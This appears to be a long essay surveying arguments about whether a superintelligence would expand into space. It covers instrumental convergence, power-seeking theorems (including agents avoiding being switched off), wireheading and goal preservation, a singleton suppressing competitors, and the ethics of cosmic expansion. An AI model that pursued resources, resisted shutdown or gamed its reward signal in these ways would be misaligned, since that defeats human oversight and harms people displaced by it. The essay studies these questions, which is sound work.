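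Omohundro allowed that a mind could go against the drives if its own goals conflict with them, although it would lose some efficiency. He also mentioned "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, but thought them irrelevant to most real systems. *AI prediction case study 5* divides his thesis into a weaker claim, that a generic AI design could end up with the drives, and a stronger one, that it very likely would. It finds strong evidence in Omohundro's paper for the weaker claim. The prediction that a superintelligence will expand, whoever builds it, requires the stronger one.

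### Minds that seem to want very little

A robot that wants as many games of chess as possible has an obvious reason to expand, because it can never have enough. Bostrom extended the argument to minds with more modest aims. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final, or terminal, goal. A superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He argued that we could still predict some of what it would do, because some intermediate aims raise the chances of achieving many different goals in many different situations.

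Bostrom's argument about space concerns a singleton, his term for a single top-level decision-making agency with no effective rival. He thought it "entirely unwarranted" to expect a superintelligent singleton to stop acquiring resources once it had enough hardware for its mind and perhaps a pleasant virtual world. With mature technology, it could turn raw matter into nearly anything it valued, such as faster thought, new lives, backup systems or defences, and such projects could easily use up more than one planet. Raw matter would also become easier to obtain. Once the singleton had launched a single probe that could build more probes, reaching the rest of the reachable universe would take almost no further effort, so expansion could be worthwhile even if it had little use for what it gained.

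Bostrom applied this argument even to a mind that cares only about what happens on its home planet. Such a mind could use distant matter to build computers that work out better ways to run the planet, and to surround it with ever stronger defences. Each addition would help less than the one before, but would also take less effort, so the process might continue indefinitely. Bostrom concluded that a very wide range of goals would lead a singleton to send out probes in every direction. Its territory would grow as a rough sphere, at some fraction of the speed of light, until the expansion of the universe had carried everything else out of reach.

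The sphere would probably have to contain minds as well as raw material and paperclips. Paperclips can't respond to an accident or an attack, and if help is years away even at the speed of light, a mind that wanted its paperclips to last would have to station other minds among them. It would then have an instrumental reason to replicate, or even to reproduce, although its goal concerned only paperclips.

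Bostrom listed some exceptions himself. A mind that can't build probes with few resources may find that expansion isn't worthwhile, and a latecomer may find that others have taken everything. A singleton that isn't sure it will stay united might avoid technologies that could help rebels. It might also discount the future so heavily that no long-term investment is worth making.

### A second star at a millionth of the price

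We can calculate how heavily it would have to discount. Suppose a mind has one star and can use a millionth of the star's resources on a mission that will bring it a second star in 100 years. (A real mission might use more or less.) Suppose also that value is linear in resources, so two stars are worth exactly twice as much as one.

If the mind discounts the future at a rate of r per year, a star that arrives in 100 years is worth e^(−100r) stars today. The mission breaks even when this equals one millionth, so r = ln(1,000,000)/100, or about 0.138. Only a mind that discounts at more than about 14 percent a year should refuse the mission. At 3 percent, which is in the range economists use for public projects, the second star is worth about 50,000 times the resources the mission uses.

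The assumption of linear value hardly affects this. If each doubling of resources instead adds the same amount of value, the threshold falls only to about 13.4 percent, because a doubling is still far larger than the loss of a millionth. The mind's speed of thought could matter far more. If it thinks a million times faster than we do and discounts by its own experienced time, then 100 calendar years are 100 million subjective years, and a discount rate of about 0.000014 percent per subjective year is enough to make the mission not worthwhile. At 3 percent per subjective year, such a mind would turn down even a millionfold return if it had to wait more than about four hours, roughly the time light takes to reach Neptune.

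It isn't obvious that a designed mind would be impatient in this way. Humans are, but a seed AI would be only if its makers or its training had made it so. A mind might also discount the future because something could destroy it first, but expanding to a second star might reduce that danger. Better investments at home are another reason to put off the mission. Resources worth a millionth of a star, growing by 14 percent a year, become worth a whole star in a century, so a mind surrounded by unused planets should probably develop those first. Eventually, though, its solar system would run out of unused matter.

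Bostrom showed that a mind that discounts the future exponentially need not stop expanding, even though the speed of light prevents its territory from growing exponentially. A probe launched 100 million years from now will bring gains that are worth almost nothing today, but the resources it uses are also worth almost nothing today. When the time comes, the mind will face the same choice that it faced at the start.

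His reply assumes that each new star is useful where it is. If the mind must bring everything home, it waits longer for each additional light year, so even a low discount rate limits how far it would expand. At 0.1 percent a year, with the same millionfold return, it would wait at most about 13,800 years. It would collect nothing from more than about 6,900 light years away, even if its ships travelled at almost the speed of light.

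### What the theorems prove

Bostrom spoke of "a wide range" of goals without measuring it, and several researchers have since tried to make the idea precise. One early model, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares), suits questions about space particularly well because it divides the world into regions and the agent decides how much of its resources to send to each. But the model assumes certain rules about how regions change and how resources produce more resources, so we can't use it to predict what would happen in a world with other rules.

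Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a much more general result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which they illustrate with an agent at a junction. The agent can switch itself off for good, enter a room on the left or enter one on the right. Each room has two further spots. The agent can stay at either spot in the right-hand room, but at only one in the left-hand room. A reward function gives every spot a number, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time.

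Nobody knows which reward function a future AI will have, so Turner and colleagues take any function and shuffle its numbers among the spots in every possible way. They prove that at least as many shuffles favour the right-hand room as the left, and at least as many favour either room as switching off. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) strengthens the second result by showing that, for an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run, staying switched on is best in at least three-quarters of the shuffles. This is because the agent could remain forever in any of four places, and being switched off is only one of them. In a game like Pac-Man, which has far more places to end up, perhaps one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately.

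Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it, roughly, by the best reward an agent can get from its current position, averaged over many reward functions. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the switched-off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A spot in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

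The proofs concern agents that behave optimally in a world with a finite number of states, so they don't establish that outer space can be treated as a very large right-hand room. The paper only conjectures that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Patience is essential, because an agent that cares only about its next step is no more likely to go right than left if the rewards are independent random numbers.

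In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) applies the same mathematics but replaces the switched-off state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most shuffles favour going there, even if all the agent can do there is count sheep. One could reply that a sensible agent would see all these states as more or less the same. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents would want, which also weakens the argument about switching off.

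Dreamland is an even bigger problem for using these theorems to predict expansion. A mind that stays at home and builds virtual worlds can also choose among an astronomical number of states, so we can't predict from the number of states whether it would go outward or inward. To predict expansion, we need to know that the mind wants something that more matter would provide.

Thorstad also questions the shuffling. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been that person. His values came from his genes, his upbringing and his ability to learn, not from a random draw. Training didn't give Section 2's AI systems random goals either, so the share of all possible goals that favour expansion is not the probability that a trained AI would expand.

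His other complaint is that people move too quickly from the claim that power would help agents achieve many goals to the claim that many agents will pursue it, and then to the much stronger claim that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity for good. Thorstad could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. This is a good reply to those who think that instrumental convergence alone leads to catastrophe. It does less to show that a superintelligence wouldn't expand into space, since an uninhabited star has no owner. A superintelligence with all of Thorstad's scruples could take one, unless it also objected to disturbing places that nobody uses.

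In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow similarly distinguishes things that would be useful to have from things worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he won't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. People sometimes reply that a superintelligence could get resources with much smaller drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something you don't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks will be small is already assuming something about the mind's desires. This is a fair objection to Bostrom. A probe may use very little of a singleton's material, but we can't say that launching one has only small drawbacks until we know whether the mind objects to waiting, to risk or to having distant copies of itself.

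Gallow then imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are chosen at random from all possible desires. He finds that rationality alone biases Sia toward acts that leave less to chance, toward keeping her present desires, and toward acts that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias toward acquiring resources or even toward survival. Colonising other stars would give Sia more choices later, but it would also leave a good deal to chance, so the three biases don't clearly favour it.

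However, Sia's desires are unusual. They assign a random number to every complete way the world could be, so she is as likely to dislike having a second star as to like it. The goals people discuss in this debate, and most of the goals they give to machines, involve getting more of something, such as games won, theorems proved or money made. That shared feature makes matter and energy useful for them, and Gallow's result for random desires doesn't count against this. But the result does show that the orthogonality thesis can't support the prediction of expansion by itself, because if a superintelligence could want anything, we would have no reason to expect it to want a lot of something.

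Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replied to both critics with more favourable proofs. He compares situations by the probability distributions over outcomes that an agent could bring about in each. If one situation offers every distribution that another does, and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it, since the agent never does worse there and sometimes does better. If the additional distributions also give the agent a slightly better chance of getting what it wants, whatever that is, the agent is practically certain to choose that situation, unless it is indifferent between all outcomes. It will even take a small enough risk to get there.

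All-purpose resources might extend an agent's options in this way, though Tarsney says that this takes "quite a bit of idealization". He also admits that real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others. For example, a mind that uses a millionth of its star to launch a probe can no longer use the whole star at home. Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on the mind's goals.

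Tarsney then proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. His proof uses a choice that, with ten possible outcomes, lets an agent either rule out any one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely, or raise any one outcome's probability to 1/4 and leave each of the others at 1/12. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster should rule out the disaster, which makes it certain of a good result instead of 11/12 certain. An agent that cares about only one outcome should raise that outcome's probability, which gives it a 1/4 chance of getting what it wants instead of 1/9. Because the better option depends on the agent's goal, it makes no sense to ask which one gives more power in general.

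Tarsney calls these agents "easy to please" and "hard to please", and the difference between them resembles the one between Bradbury and Yudkowsky. A hard-to-please mind, such as one that wants as many happy people or paperclips as possible, would want raw material. An easy-to-please mind would mainly want protection from a few bad outcomes, and it would decide whether to expand based on where it thought those outcomes might come from.

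The results are more informative about agents that could gain near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. According to Tarsney, most agents that maximise expected utility would be tempted by such power unless they already expected to do very well or would have to give up a great deal to get it. He thinks we may learn relatively little from convergence in a world of many competing powers. Bostrom's singleton could gain near-absolute power, but it may already expect to do very well without it.

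### Goals that could stop at home

A short-term goal is the simplest exception. Gallow imagines that Sia only wants to deliver a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would be irrational because it would only delay the milk. A deadline has a similar effect. If a mind wants something done at home within 50 years and doesn't care what happens afterwards, it can't use anything from more than 25 light years away, even if its ships travel at the speed of light.

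A bounded goal, which the mind can achieve completely, is harder to judge. Bostrom's example is making exactly 32 paperclips. Once it had made them, a mind that maximised expected utility could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there really were 32 and that they all met the specifications. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but if checking sacrificed nothing the mind cared about and it had nothing better to do, it would keep checking and acquire more resources to do so.

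But expanding carries risks too. Suppose the mind thinks there is one chance in a billion that it has miscounted, and that computing power from a second star would cut this to one in ten billion. If there is one chance in 100 million that building the probes would cause an accident that ruins the paperclips, it should stay at home. The colonies might also become a threat to the paperclips. For a bounded goal, the decision depends on whether expanding reduces the chance of error by more than it adds to the chance of harm. Both amounts are tiny, and people have little basis for guessing which one a superintelligence would find larger.

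Nathaniel Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments like Bostrom's assume that resources promote an agent's goal, so they need an account of what promoting a goal means. If anything that raises the probability of success counts, then recounting 32 paperclips for the two-hundredth time promotes the goal of making 32 paperclips. Most people would say that recounting stopped promoting the goal long before that, and an AI trained on ordinary instructions might well interpret its task the same way.

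Designers could also build a mind that doesn't maximise. It might accept the first plan it found with, say, a 99 percent chance of success. Such a mind would have no reason to expand just to improve that chance. But it would still launch a fleet of probes if the first acceptable plan included one, because it would have no reason to avoid expanding.

To rule this out, the designers could make the mind dislike using resources. Omohundro suggested goals with built-in limits on resource use, though he expected the pressure to acquire more to remain. He gave his reason in the Memphis talk, while discussing how to stop an AI from modifying itself. If its designers gave it a revulsion to changing its own code, it might build another agent to do the work it was unwilling to do itself. Similarly, a mind with a limit on the matter it controls could create an independent mind with no such limit, and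 so expand by reproducing.

This would happen only if the limit kept the mind from something it wanted. Suppose the mind dislikes every change to distant matter that results from its actions, including the actions of anything it builds. It would then have no reason to use a proxy. The designers would have to define this dislike very carefully and make it strong enough to outweigh everything the mind's other goals could gain from a whole galaxy.

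### A mind that corrupts its own purpose

Wireheading means producing one's own reward signal directly instead of achieving what the signal was meant to track. The name comes from experiments in which rats with wires in their brains' pleasure centres gave up food and sex to keep pressing a button. Omohundro explained how a chess robot could do the same. The robot has a register that records how many games it has won. If its goal is to maximise that number, it can stop playing and just increase the number. Changing the register doesn't help if the goal is to win actual games. The reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues found in o3 suggests that training can produce goals that wireheading would satisfy.

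*The Singularity* (2006), a blog essay, predicts that a superintelligence would almost inevitably end up like the rats. The essay defines intelligence as purposeful information processing and argues that purpose always comes from some kind of selection. Living things get their purpose from natural selection, while machines have so far got theirs from the people who choose which ones to build. A machine would acquire its own purpose only if it could reproduce without human help, and the essay predicts that superintelligence will arrive before machines can do this because it is so difficult.

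The essay then describes a problem it calls self-corruption. A sufficiently intelligent being can outwit the internal mechanisms that measure whether it is achieving its goals, as people do when they use contraception or take heroin. Natural selection limits this in people, since those who enjoy alcohol too much have presumably left fewer descendants. Nothing comparable would restrain a single giant machine that didn't reproduce, and in the essay's scenario it would avoid reproducing partly because new machines might threaten it. It might corrupt itself three minutes after reaching the height of its powers. If it remained stable, it would take control of the available resources, prevent any competitor from arising, and then do nothing. It wouldn't care about conquering space, "because it has no reason to care". The essay therefore urges people to develop space travel before they develop such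 a machine.

Parts of this are outdated. AI companies already run huge numbers of copies of the same model, so replication turned out to be easy, at least in software. The picture of the idle machine also contradicts itself. If the machine wants no competitors, and competitors could come from space, it has a reason to care about space. It might want the simple guard machines that Bradbury suggested.

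A mind that can foresee the effects of changing itself could protect its own goals, so selection may not be the only way to keep a mind's purpose intact. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) compares such a mind to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people. Gallow found that even random desires produce some bias toward keeping one's desires, which supports this view.

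Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, disagree. They argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. They may be right about what rationality requires. But a chess robot that still wants to win real games while deciding whether to care only about its register has an ordinary reason to refuse the change if it can see that it would win fewer games. The argument for refusing the pill also doesn't apply to a mind whose goal was always to increase the number in its register. Increasing the number directly wouldn't corrupt that mind's goal, so the essay's prediction is most plausible there.

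A wirehead might still expand. If the robot wants the largest possible number in its register, it needs memory to store the digits. About 300 bits can record a number larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but every further bit doubles the number the register can hold, so this robot would want to turn every star it could reach into memory. If the register has a fixed maximum, the robot can fill it in an instant, but it might then want to keep it full for as long as possible. The Sun has about five billion years of ordinary burning left, and accidents or other agents could interrupt the robot much sooner, so it would have a reason to collect fuel, spare parts and defences, as Bostrom's mind does for its 32 paperclips.

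This reply works for minds that care about how long their satisfaction will last and how certain it is. It fails for a robot that only wants its register to be full now, and for one that discounts the future too heavily to think another star is worth the effort of reaching it. A robot that wants to have filled its register at least once has no reason to do more after that, unless it doubts its memory. The reply also fails if wireheading destroys the robot's ability to plan, as heavy drug use can in people.

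Finally, the argument for expansion may fail for the kind of mind the essay describes. Suppose the mind wants to feel certain that its pleasure will last. It can already change its record of success, and its estimate of the danger is probably stored nearby. Setting that estimate to zero would take much less effort than building a fleet of probes, and would satisfy the mind just as well until something destroyed it.

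## Would a benevolent superintelligence have a duty to expand?

A chess robot would want other stars as raw material. In his message of 9 September 2002, Yudkowsky considered a civilisation that would want them for moral reasons. He imagined it as "enlightened, moral, altruistic" and past its own Singularity, and went through the states in which it might find matter:

1. Matter may already make up the civilisation's own citizens, which is the state Yudkowsky preferred.
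2. It may be lifeless, like a star. Yudkowsky thought this rather pointless and would turn the star into more citizens.
3. It may consist of replicators that evolve but feel nothing. To him these were morally much the same as stars.
4. It may be intelligent beings who evolved and have not yet had a Singularity. Their lives are hideous compared with the citizens' lives, so the civilisation should come and rescue them.
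5. It may be another enlightened civilisation. This is worth visiting, because an exchange of information would add to the universe's total of unduplicated complexity.
6. It may be the dangerous result of a Singularity that went wrong. The civilisation would want to know where these are and perhaps act against them, and would much prefer to arrive beforehand.

He thought the danger from failed Singularities was reason enough to catalogue all the matter in the universe. The only alternative he allowed was to flee into a small private universe. In a postscript he volunteered for Contact, the branch of Iain Banks's fictional Culture that deals with other societies.

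Yudkowsky admitted that nobody knows what smarter-than-human minds would choose, but he thought that sitting and contemplating one's navel was the more anthropomorphic choice. He didn't explain why, but presumably he meant that contented withdrawal is a human trait. People withdraw from the world because they are tired or old, or because they have enough and more would bring them little. A designed mind need not have these limits. If it prefers a galaxy full of happy people to an empty one, it needs some reason to stop acting on that preference at the edge of its solar system.

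The accusation applies equally to predictions of expansion, since missionaries and conquerors are human characters too. When Bradbury compared reproduction with self-preservation the next day, he said the choice depended on whether exploring a new path of development was worth more than extending an existing one, which he called a subjective value judgement. That seems right. To predict what a mind would do, we need to look at what it values, because its resemblance to a hermit or a missionary is little help.

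### The moral premises

Yudkowsky's argument depends on at least three moral premises. Turning stars into citizens makes sense if additional good lives make the universe better. Helping less fortunate peoples makes sense if a civilisation owes rescue to those in misery. Both projects extend to the whole universe only if distance doesn't matter morally, so that someone suffering a million light years away has the same claim to help as a neighbour.

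His other reasons for expanding rest on weaker assumptions. A civilisation could look for failed Singularities purely in self-defence. It could also want to grow without wanting to reproduce, as Yudkowsky remarked. Existing citizens could use a second star to think and remember more, although Bradbury replied that the benefits of extra matter shrink as signals take longer to cross it.

A year later, Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, calculated what follows from the premise about additional lives. "Suns are illuminating and heating empty rooms," he wrote, while an advanced civilisation could use their energy to support people. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10^13 stars. Bostrom assumed that a civilisation could get 10^42 operations per second of computing power from each star, a figure he took from an essay on Matrioshka brains by Bradbury,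 the list's leading sceptic about expansion. A human brain needs perhaps 10^17 operations per second. One star could therefore power 10^25 human minds at once, and the supercluster 10^38.

If each life lasts about a century, every century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives, or about 10^29 per second by Bostrom's calculation. His much more cautious estimate, which assumes no simulated people and only ten billion biological humans around each star, still loses more than ten trillion lives per second. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of a chapter in his later book, gives a total of 10^58 simulated lives for all the matter and energy we might eventually reach.

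Bostrom concluded that people should be careful rather than hurry to colonise space. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years loses at most about one percent of what a civilisation could achieve. Reducing the risk of never colonising at all by one percentage point outweighs that loss.

Bostrom was advising humans, but the same calculation applies to a superintelligence that already exists. Suppose it could use the supercluster for a billion years and spends the first thousand deciding whether it should. By his figures, it gives up 10^39 lives, a millionth of the total. If there is more than one chance in a million that thinking longer would prevent a ruinous mistake, it should wait. So even if it has a duty to expand, it has plenty of time to consider objections first.

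### Who gave you the stars?

Atkins asked whether Yudkowsky was assuming that one civilisation should have a say over all the matter it could influence, and whether he believed in a moral duty to organise matter as complexly as possible. She wrote that stars are pretty and might have planets with life on them, now or later. She also asked whether the potential of simple replicators to evolve into sentient beings changed what a powerful mind might do to them.

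For most of its history, Earth held only organisms that Yudkowsky would have put in the same moral category as stars. If a civilisation had acted on his list then, humans would never have evolved. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, agrees with Yudkowsky about the organisms themselves. He argues that only conscious beings can be better or worse off, so microbes have no welfare to protect, though their scientific interest might justify a delay. He also doubts that a sterile world can have rights, but he thinks it would be morally grotesque to put a giant roller coaster around Olympus Mons, the great volcano on Mars. However, this leaves open how to treat beings who might exist in a billion years if nobody interferes. Someone who counts only the total number of good lives would usually favour the lives that could replace them.

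People who already exist could be outweighed in the same way. By Bostrom's figures, the Sun could support about 10^15 times as many simulated minds as there are humans on Earth. A civilisation that cared only about the total would have a strong reason to take the Sun and little reason to ask us first. It could probably still save us by copying us into its computers. Atkins foresaw this kind of rescue and asked how Yudkowsky could be sure it would differ from destroying a form of life and rearranging its matter "into entities more to your liking".

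*Three Worlds Collide* (Yudkowsky, 2009), a later science fiction novella, describes a similar danger. Humans meet the Super Happy People, who seem benevolent and want to abolish suffering by fundamentally changing human minds. The obvious safeguard is consent. A rescuer could offer medicine or a new body and accept a refusal. Atkins's objection is much weaker against a civilisation that does this. Consent doesn't help everyone, though, since infants and animals can't give it, and a people who had never heard of computers would struggle to understand what they were accepting.

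Atkins also questioned the plan to deal with failed Singularities. She asked who decides what counts as hostile, and what would stop a nervous civilisation from dropping a big rock on any developing life that looked remotely threatening. A civilisation that wiped out or absorbed potential enemies too readily would soon be seen by others as a potential enemy itself.

More than twenty years later, Bostrom (2024) made a similar point in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*. He uses "cosmic host" for whatever beings have the most influence at the largest scale, such as other superintelligences, and thinks their preferences or agreements may amount to norms. He suggests that we may have both moral and prudential reasons to build a superintelligence that would be a good cosmic citizen, and that insisting on our own norms at all costs may be arrogant. *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects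 that his argument depends on poorly supported assumptions about what superintelligences and aliens want. Atkins's point about making enemies requires less, because a civilisation only has to think somebody stronger might be watching.

### Leaving other civilisations alone

Bradbury had a different reason for restraint. He argued that there are so many possible designs for nanotechnology that almost every civilisation develops in a unique way, and that outsiders who interfere corrupt this development. He thought a civilisation presumably had more extropic potential than its individual members, so saving a person might divert the civilisation from its path. If the galaxy held a billion civilisations, he thought losing one might even be a "necessary extropic evil", provided that its experiment could save dozens of others later.

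He recognised this as *Star Trek*'s non-interference rule, the Prime Directive. *The Prime Directive* (Michaud, 2015) quotes it from a 1968 episode: "No interference with the social development of said planet." Bradbury had defended the rule on the list in November 1999 against Billy Brown, another subscriber. Brown argued that if primitive sentient life has value, it is immoral to let primitives die while they struggle towards understanding, and if it has none, a superintelligence might as well convert the solar system into something that has value. Bradbury answered that one more supercomputer adds almost nothing to a galaxy that already has 200 billion of them, while an undisturbed planet might produce something entirely new.

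This is a good reason to value unusual civilisations, but the people who suffer for the novelty are not the ones who benefit from it. A child who dies of an infection gains nothing from how unusual her civilisation is. Bradbury partly accepted this, since he thought compassion required saving people who would die "non-informative deaths". That exception could cover nearly everybody. For most of human history, roughly half of all children died before adulthood, and an observer who had seen the first few million of those deaths would have learned little from the next.

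Charlie Stross, a science fiction writer on the list, asked whether a visitor could save them without disturbing the experiment, by secretly recording each person's state as they died. In 1999 Bradbury had similarly suggested that any justified miracles should be "cloaked". Such a rescue would take very little matter. If about 100 billion humans have died, running each of them at 10^17 operations per second would use one part in 10^14 of the computing power that Bostrom expects from a star. But secret rescue would not prevent suffering before death, and the people saved would have no chance to refuse.

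People on the list also disagreed about whether anyone would obey a rule of non-interference. Yudkowsky thought in 1999 that it would work only if the first species to gain power imposed it on all the others by force. Bradbury replied that rational species could reach the same conclusion independently, as hyenas learn not to attack lions. He imagined the galaxy full of broadcasts of "The History of Failed Contacts", aimed at emerging species. But these broadcasts would show a young species that it was far behind everyone else, and Bradbury wanted to spare it that shock.

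Even if the rule is right, it restricts expansion less than it seems to. A billion civilisations among 200 billion stars would leave 199 of every 200 stars without one. A considerate civilisation might avoid dismantling stars that its neighbours could see, but it could use others. If Yudkowsky was right that the rule has to be backed by force, a civilisation that followed it would have to post guards around young worlds to keep less scrupulous visitors away.

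### Does it matter if nobody is there?

Moral theories disagree most about lifeless matter. Bostrom's argument is strongest under totalism, the view that a world is better the more welfare it contains in total. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, explicitly assume that additional beings count as good if their welfare is positive and as bad if it is negative. The best-known difficulty for totalism is the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose lives are wonderful. Totalism could therefore imply that a civilisation should fill the galaxies with people whose lives are barely worth living.

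Averagism is the view that a world is better the higher the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. Gottlieb says it favours a large future, because lives have been improving and a long run of better ones would raise the average. But if one star can support 10^25 happy minds, the roughly 100 billion humans who lived before them barely affect the average, so adding a second star full of equally happy minds would barely raise it. Under averagism, there is therefore reason to colonise a second star only if the extra matter would make each life better.

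Those who hold a strict person-affecting view care about making people happy and see no value in making additional happy people. Gottlieb quotes the philosopher John Broome's argument for part of this view: if a woman had never lived, there would have been no "her" for this to be worse for. On this view, an empty galaxy is no loss to anybody. But the view does support rescuing people on other planets, who will exist whatever the civilisation does, and protecting them from a failed Singularity. It could also support some colonisation for the sake of existing citizens. Bostrom noted that money adds little to a person's welfare once basic needs are met, but that a superintelligent civilisation might be able to turn matter into longer lives and greater mental powers without such diminishing returns.

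Other views give priority to preventing suffering. Gottlieb borrows a test from the researcher David Althaus to measure how much priority someone gives it. Suppose you could create a perfect society, but 100 other people in the same world would suffer extremely. How many happy people would there have to be before you would create it? Someone who answers one million gives each sufferer 10,000 times the weight of each happy person. Someone who refuses at any number may be a strong negative utilitarian, who holds that only suffering counts.

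People who answer with very high numbers tend to worry about colonisation. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) warns that humans or a misaligned AI could cause suffering on a cosmic scale by colonising space. Tomasik's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011) estimates a chance of about 70 percent that human or post-human colonisation would increase total suffering. Colonists might spread wild animals to new planets, run simulations whose inhabitants feel pain, or use computer programs that suffer as they work.

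He considers "cosmic rescue missions", the philosopher David Pearce's phrase for probes that would relieve the suffering of wild animals on other planets. He still expects colonisation to do more harm than good, even if every planet has such animals and the colonists are committed to helping them. Life on a planet uses only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, so colonists who captured the rest could run vastly more minds. Total suffering would then rise unless very few of those minds suffered. This is a strong objection to using stars to run more minds, but it doesn't apply to a rescuer who helps the animals and leaves the star alone.

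Ćirković (2019) is more optimistic. His paper, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, replies to Phil Torres, who had argued that colonisation would lead to war and enormous suffering. Ćirković agrees that such risks belong in any discussion of the long-term future, but he finds Torres's picture of endless conflict unpersuasive and worries that this view could delay or prevent human flourishing in space.

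Tomasik also works out when someone who wants to minimise suffering should colonise space anyway, to get there before somebody worse. Suppose that aliens would cause one unit of suffering and compassionate colonists half a unit. Colonising is then better if the chance that aliens would otherwise come is above 50 percent. If the colonists also have an even chance of losing control to forces that would cause as much suffering as the aliens, the threshold rises to 75 percent. Tomasik doubts that the chance of aliens coming is that high.

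A benevolent superintelligence with stable goals would face a lower threshold for expanding, because it would be unlikely to lose control. If it could also keep the suffering it caused to a twentieth of what the aliens would cause, a 5 percent chance of aliens would be enough. It might do even better by using simple machines to keep the aliens out and leaving the stars as they are. But a mind that cared only about suffering could also end it by killing everyone who suffers, and Atkins's falling rock would be a very efficient way to do so. Whether a superintelligence would rescue those who suffer or kill them therefore depends on what it values besides ending suffering.

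### Observers, guards and settlers

These arguments are about what a civilisation should do, so they predict what a superintelligence will do only if it has the right values. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows for highly intelligent minds with no interest in anyone's welfare. Tomasik adds that even if there is a moral truth and a superintelligence discovers it, the superintelligence might not care, just as many brilliant people know what farm animals suffer and still eat meat. Bradbury thought it an open question whether minds after the Singularity would bother to preserve ordinary humans, and compared this to his own treatment of spiders, which he put outside when that was easy and squashed when it wasn't.

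Some list members thought such predictions were overconfident. When John Grigg predicted on 13 September that advanced civilisations would have a prime directive, a subscriber who signed as Dale complained that people were using "singularity", a word for how little we can foresee, while describing the future "with the confidence of lab techs stimulating their squids". The complaint applies equally to Yudkowsky's rescuers and Bradbury's observers. It is weaker if people succeed in building a benevolent superintelligence, because they would then know something about its values, though perhaps not which population ethics it would settle on.

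A benevolent mind might also do most of what Yudkowsky wanted without settling anywhere. Only the plan to turn stars and simple replicators into citizens requires large amounts of matter. If each of the 10^13 stars in the Virgo Supercluster had a one-tonne observer, the observers would together weigh, without fuel, about as much as an asteroid 20 kilometres across. They could find suffering peoples and failed Singularities, and guards or rescuers could follow where needed. Totalists would still object to leaving the stars empty, but people who believe in rescue, protecting existing people or preventing suffering could all support such a network. It would be very hard to see from Earth.

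The guards would need weapons and also minds that could decide alone when to act. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is 4.2 light years away, so a guard there that noticed a dangerous AI being developed would wait more than eight years for advice from home. The AI might finish improving itself long before that. The civilisation would therefore have to settle Atkins's question about what counts as "gone wrong" before it launched the guards.

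## Would natural selection favour expanding minds whatever most of them wanted?

A civilisation needs some motive to expand, such as wanting raw material or wanting to rescue people. Leitl thought it hardly mattered what most civilisations wanted. In January 2000, Gary Tripp asked why anyone with a planet-sized computer to live in would venture outward. "Because it can," Leitl answered, and because a sufficiently diverse population will eventually try every kind of behaviour. Many kinds of behaviour are compatible with spreading, and the minds that spread end up occupying most of the space.

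He also found Tripp's picture too simple. The galaxy would stay empty only if every civilisation turned inward before launching anything that could carry on without it. A civilisation might lose interest in space after sending self-copying probes to its outer comets, or biological colonists out on slow ships, but the probes and colonists could keep going.

Leitl applied the same logic to ideas in September 2002, predicting that a style of reasoning that stops people breeding would die out. The argument is strongest for beliefs that children learn from their parents. Catholic priests have officially been celibate for about nine centuries, but the Church has kept recruiting new ones from other people's families. A belief in staying home could similarly spread between stars by radio, faster than any ship, but it would have to convert new colonies about as fast as the expanders founded them.

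O'Regan reached the same conclusion as Leitl. He couldn't tell whether it was better to reproduce or to concentrate on preserving oneself, so he guessed that some civilisations would do each. If even a few percent sent out "spores", their descendants would fill the galaxy and everyone else would become a very small minority. He thought a single competent civilisation with any reason to spread would be enough to cause this.

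Suppose only three of 100 civilisations expand. Each colony counts as a new civilisation, and the number of expanders doubles every generation while the other 97 stay as they are. After five generations there are 96 expanders, just under half the total. After 20 there are 3 × 2^20, or about 3.1 million, which is 99.997 percent of the total. Starting with one expander instead of three delays this by less than two generations.

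Expanders couldn't keep doubling at a steady rate, because colonies in the interior run out of empty stars and the frontier can't move faster than light. A settled sphere has to grow 26 percent wider to hold twice as many stars, so at a constant speed each doubling takes 26 percent longer than the last. The slowdown delays the result, but the 97 still fall behind.

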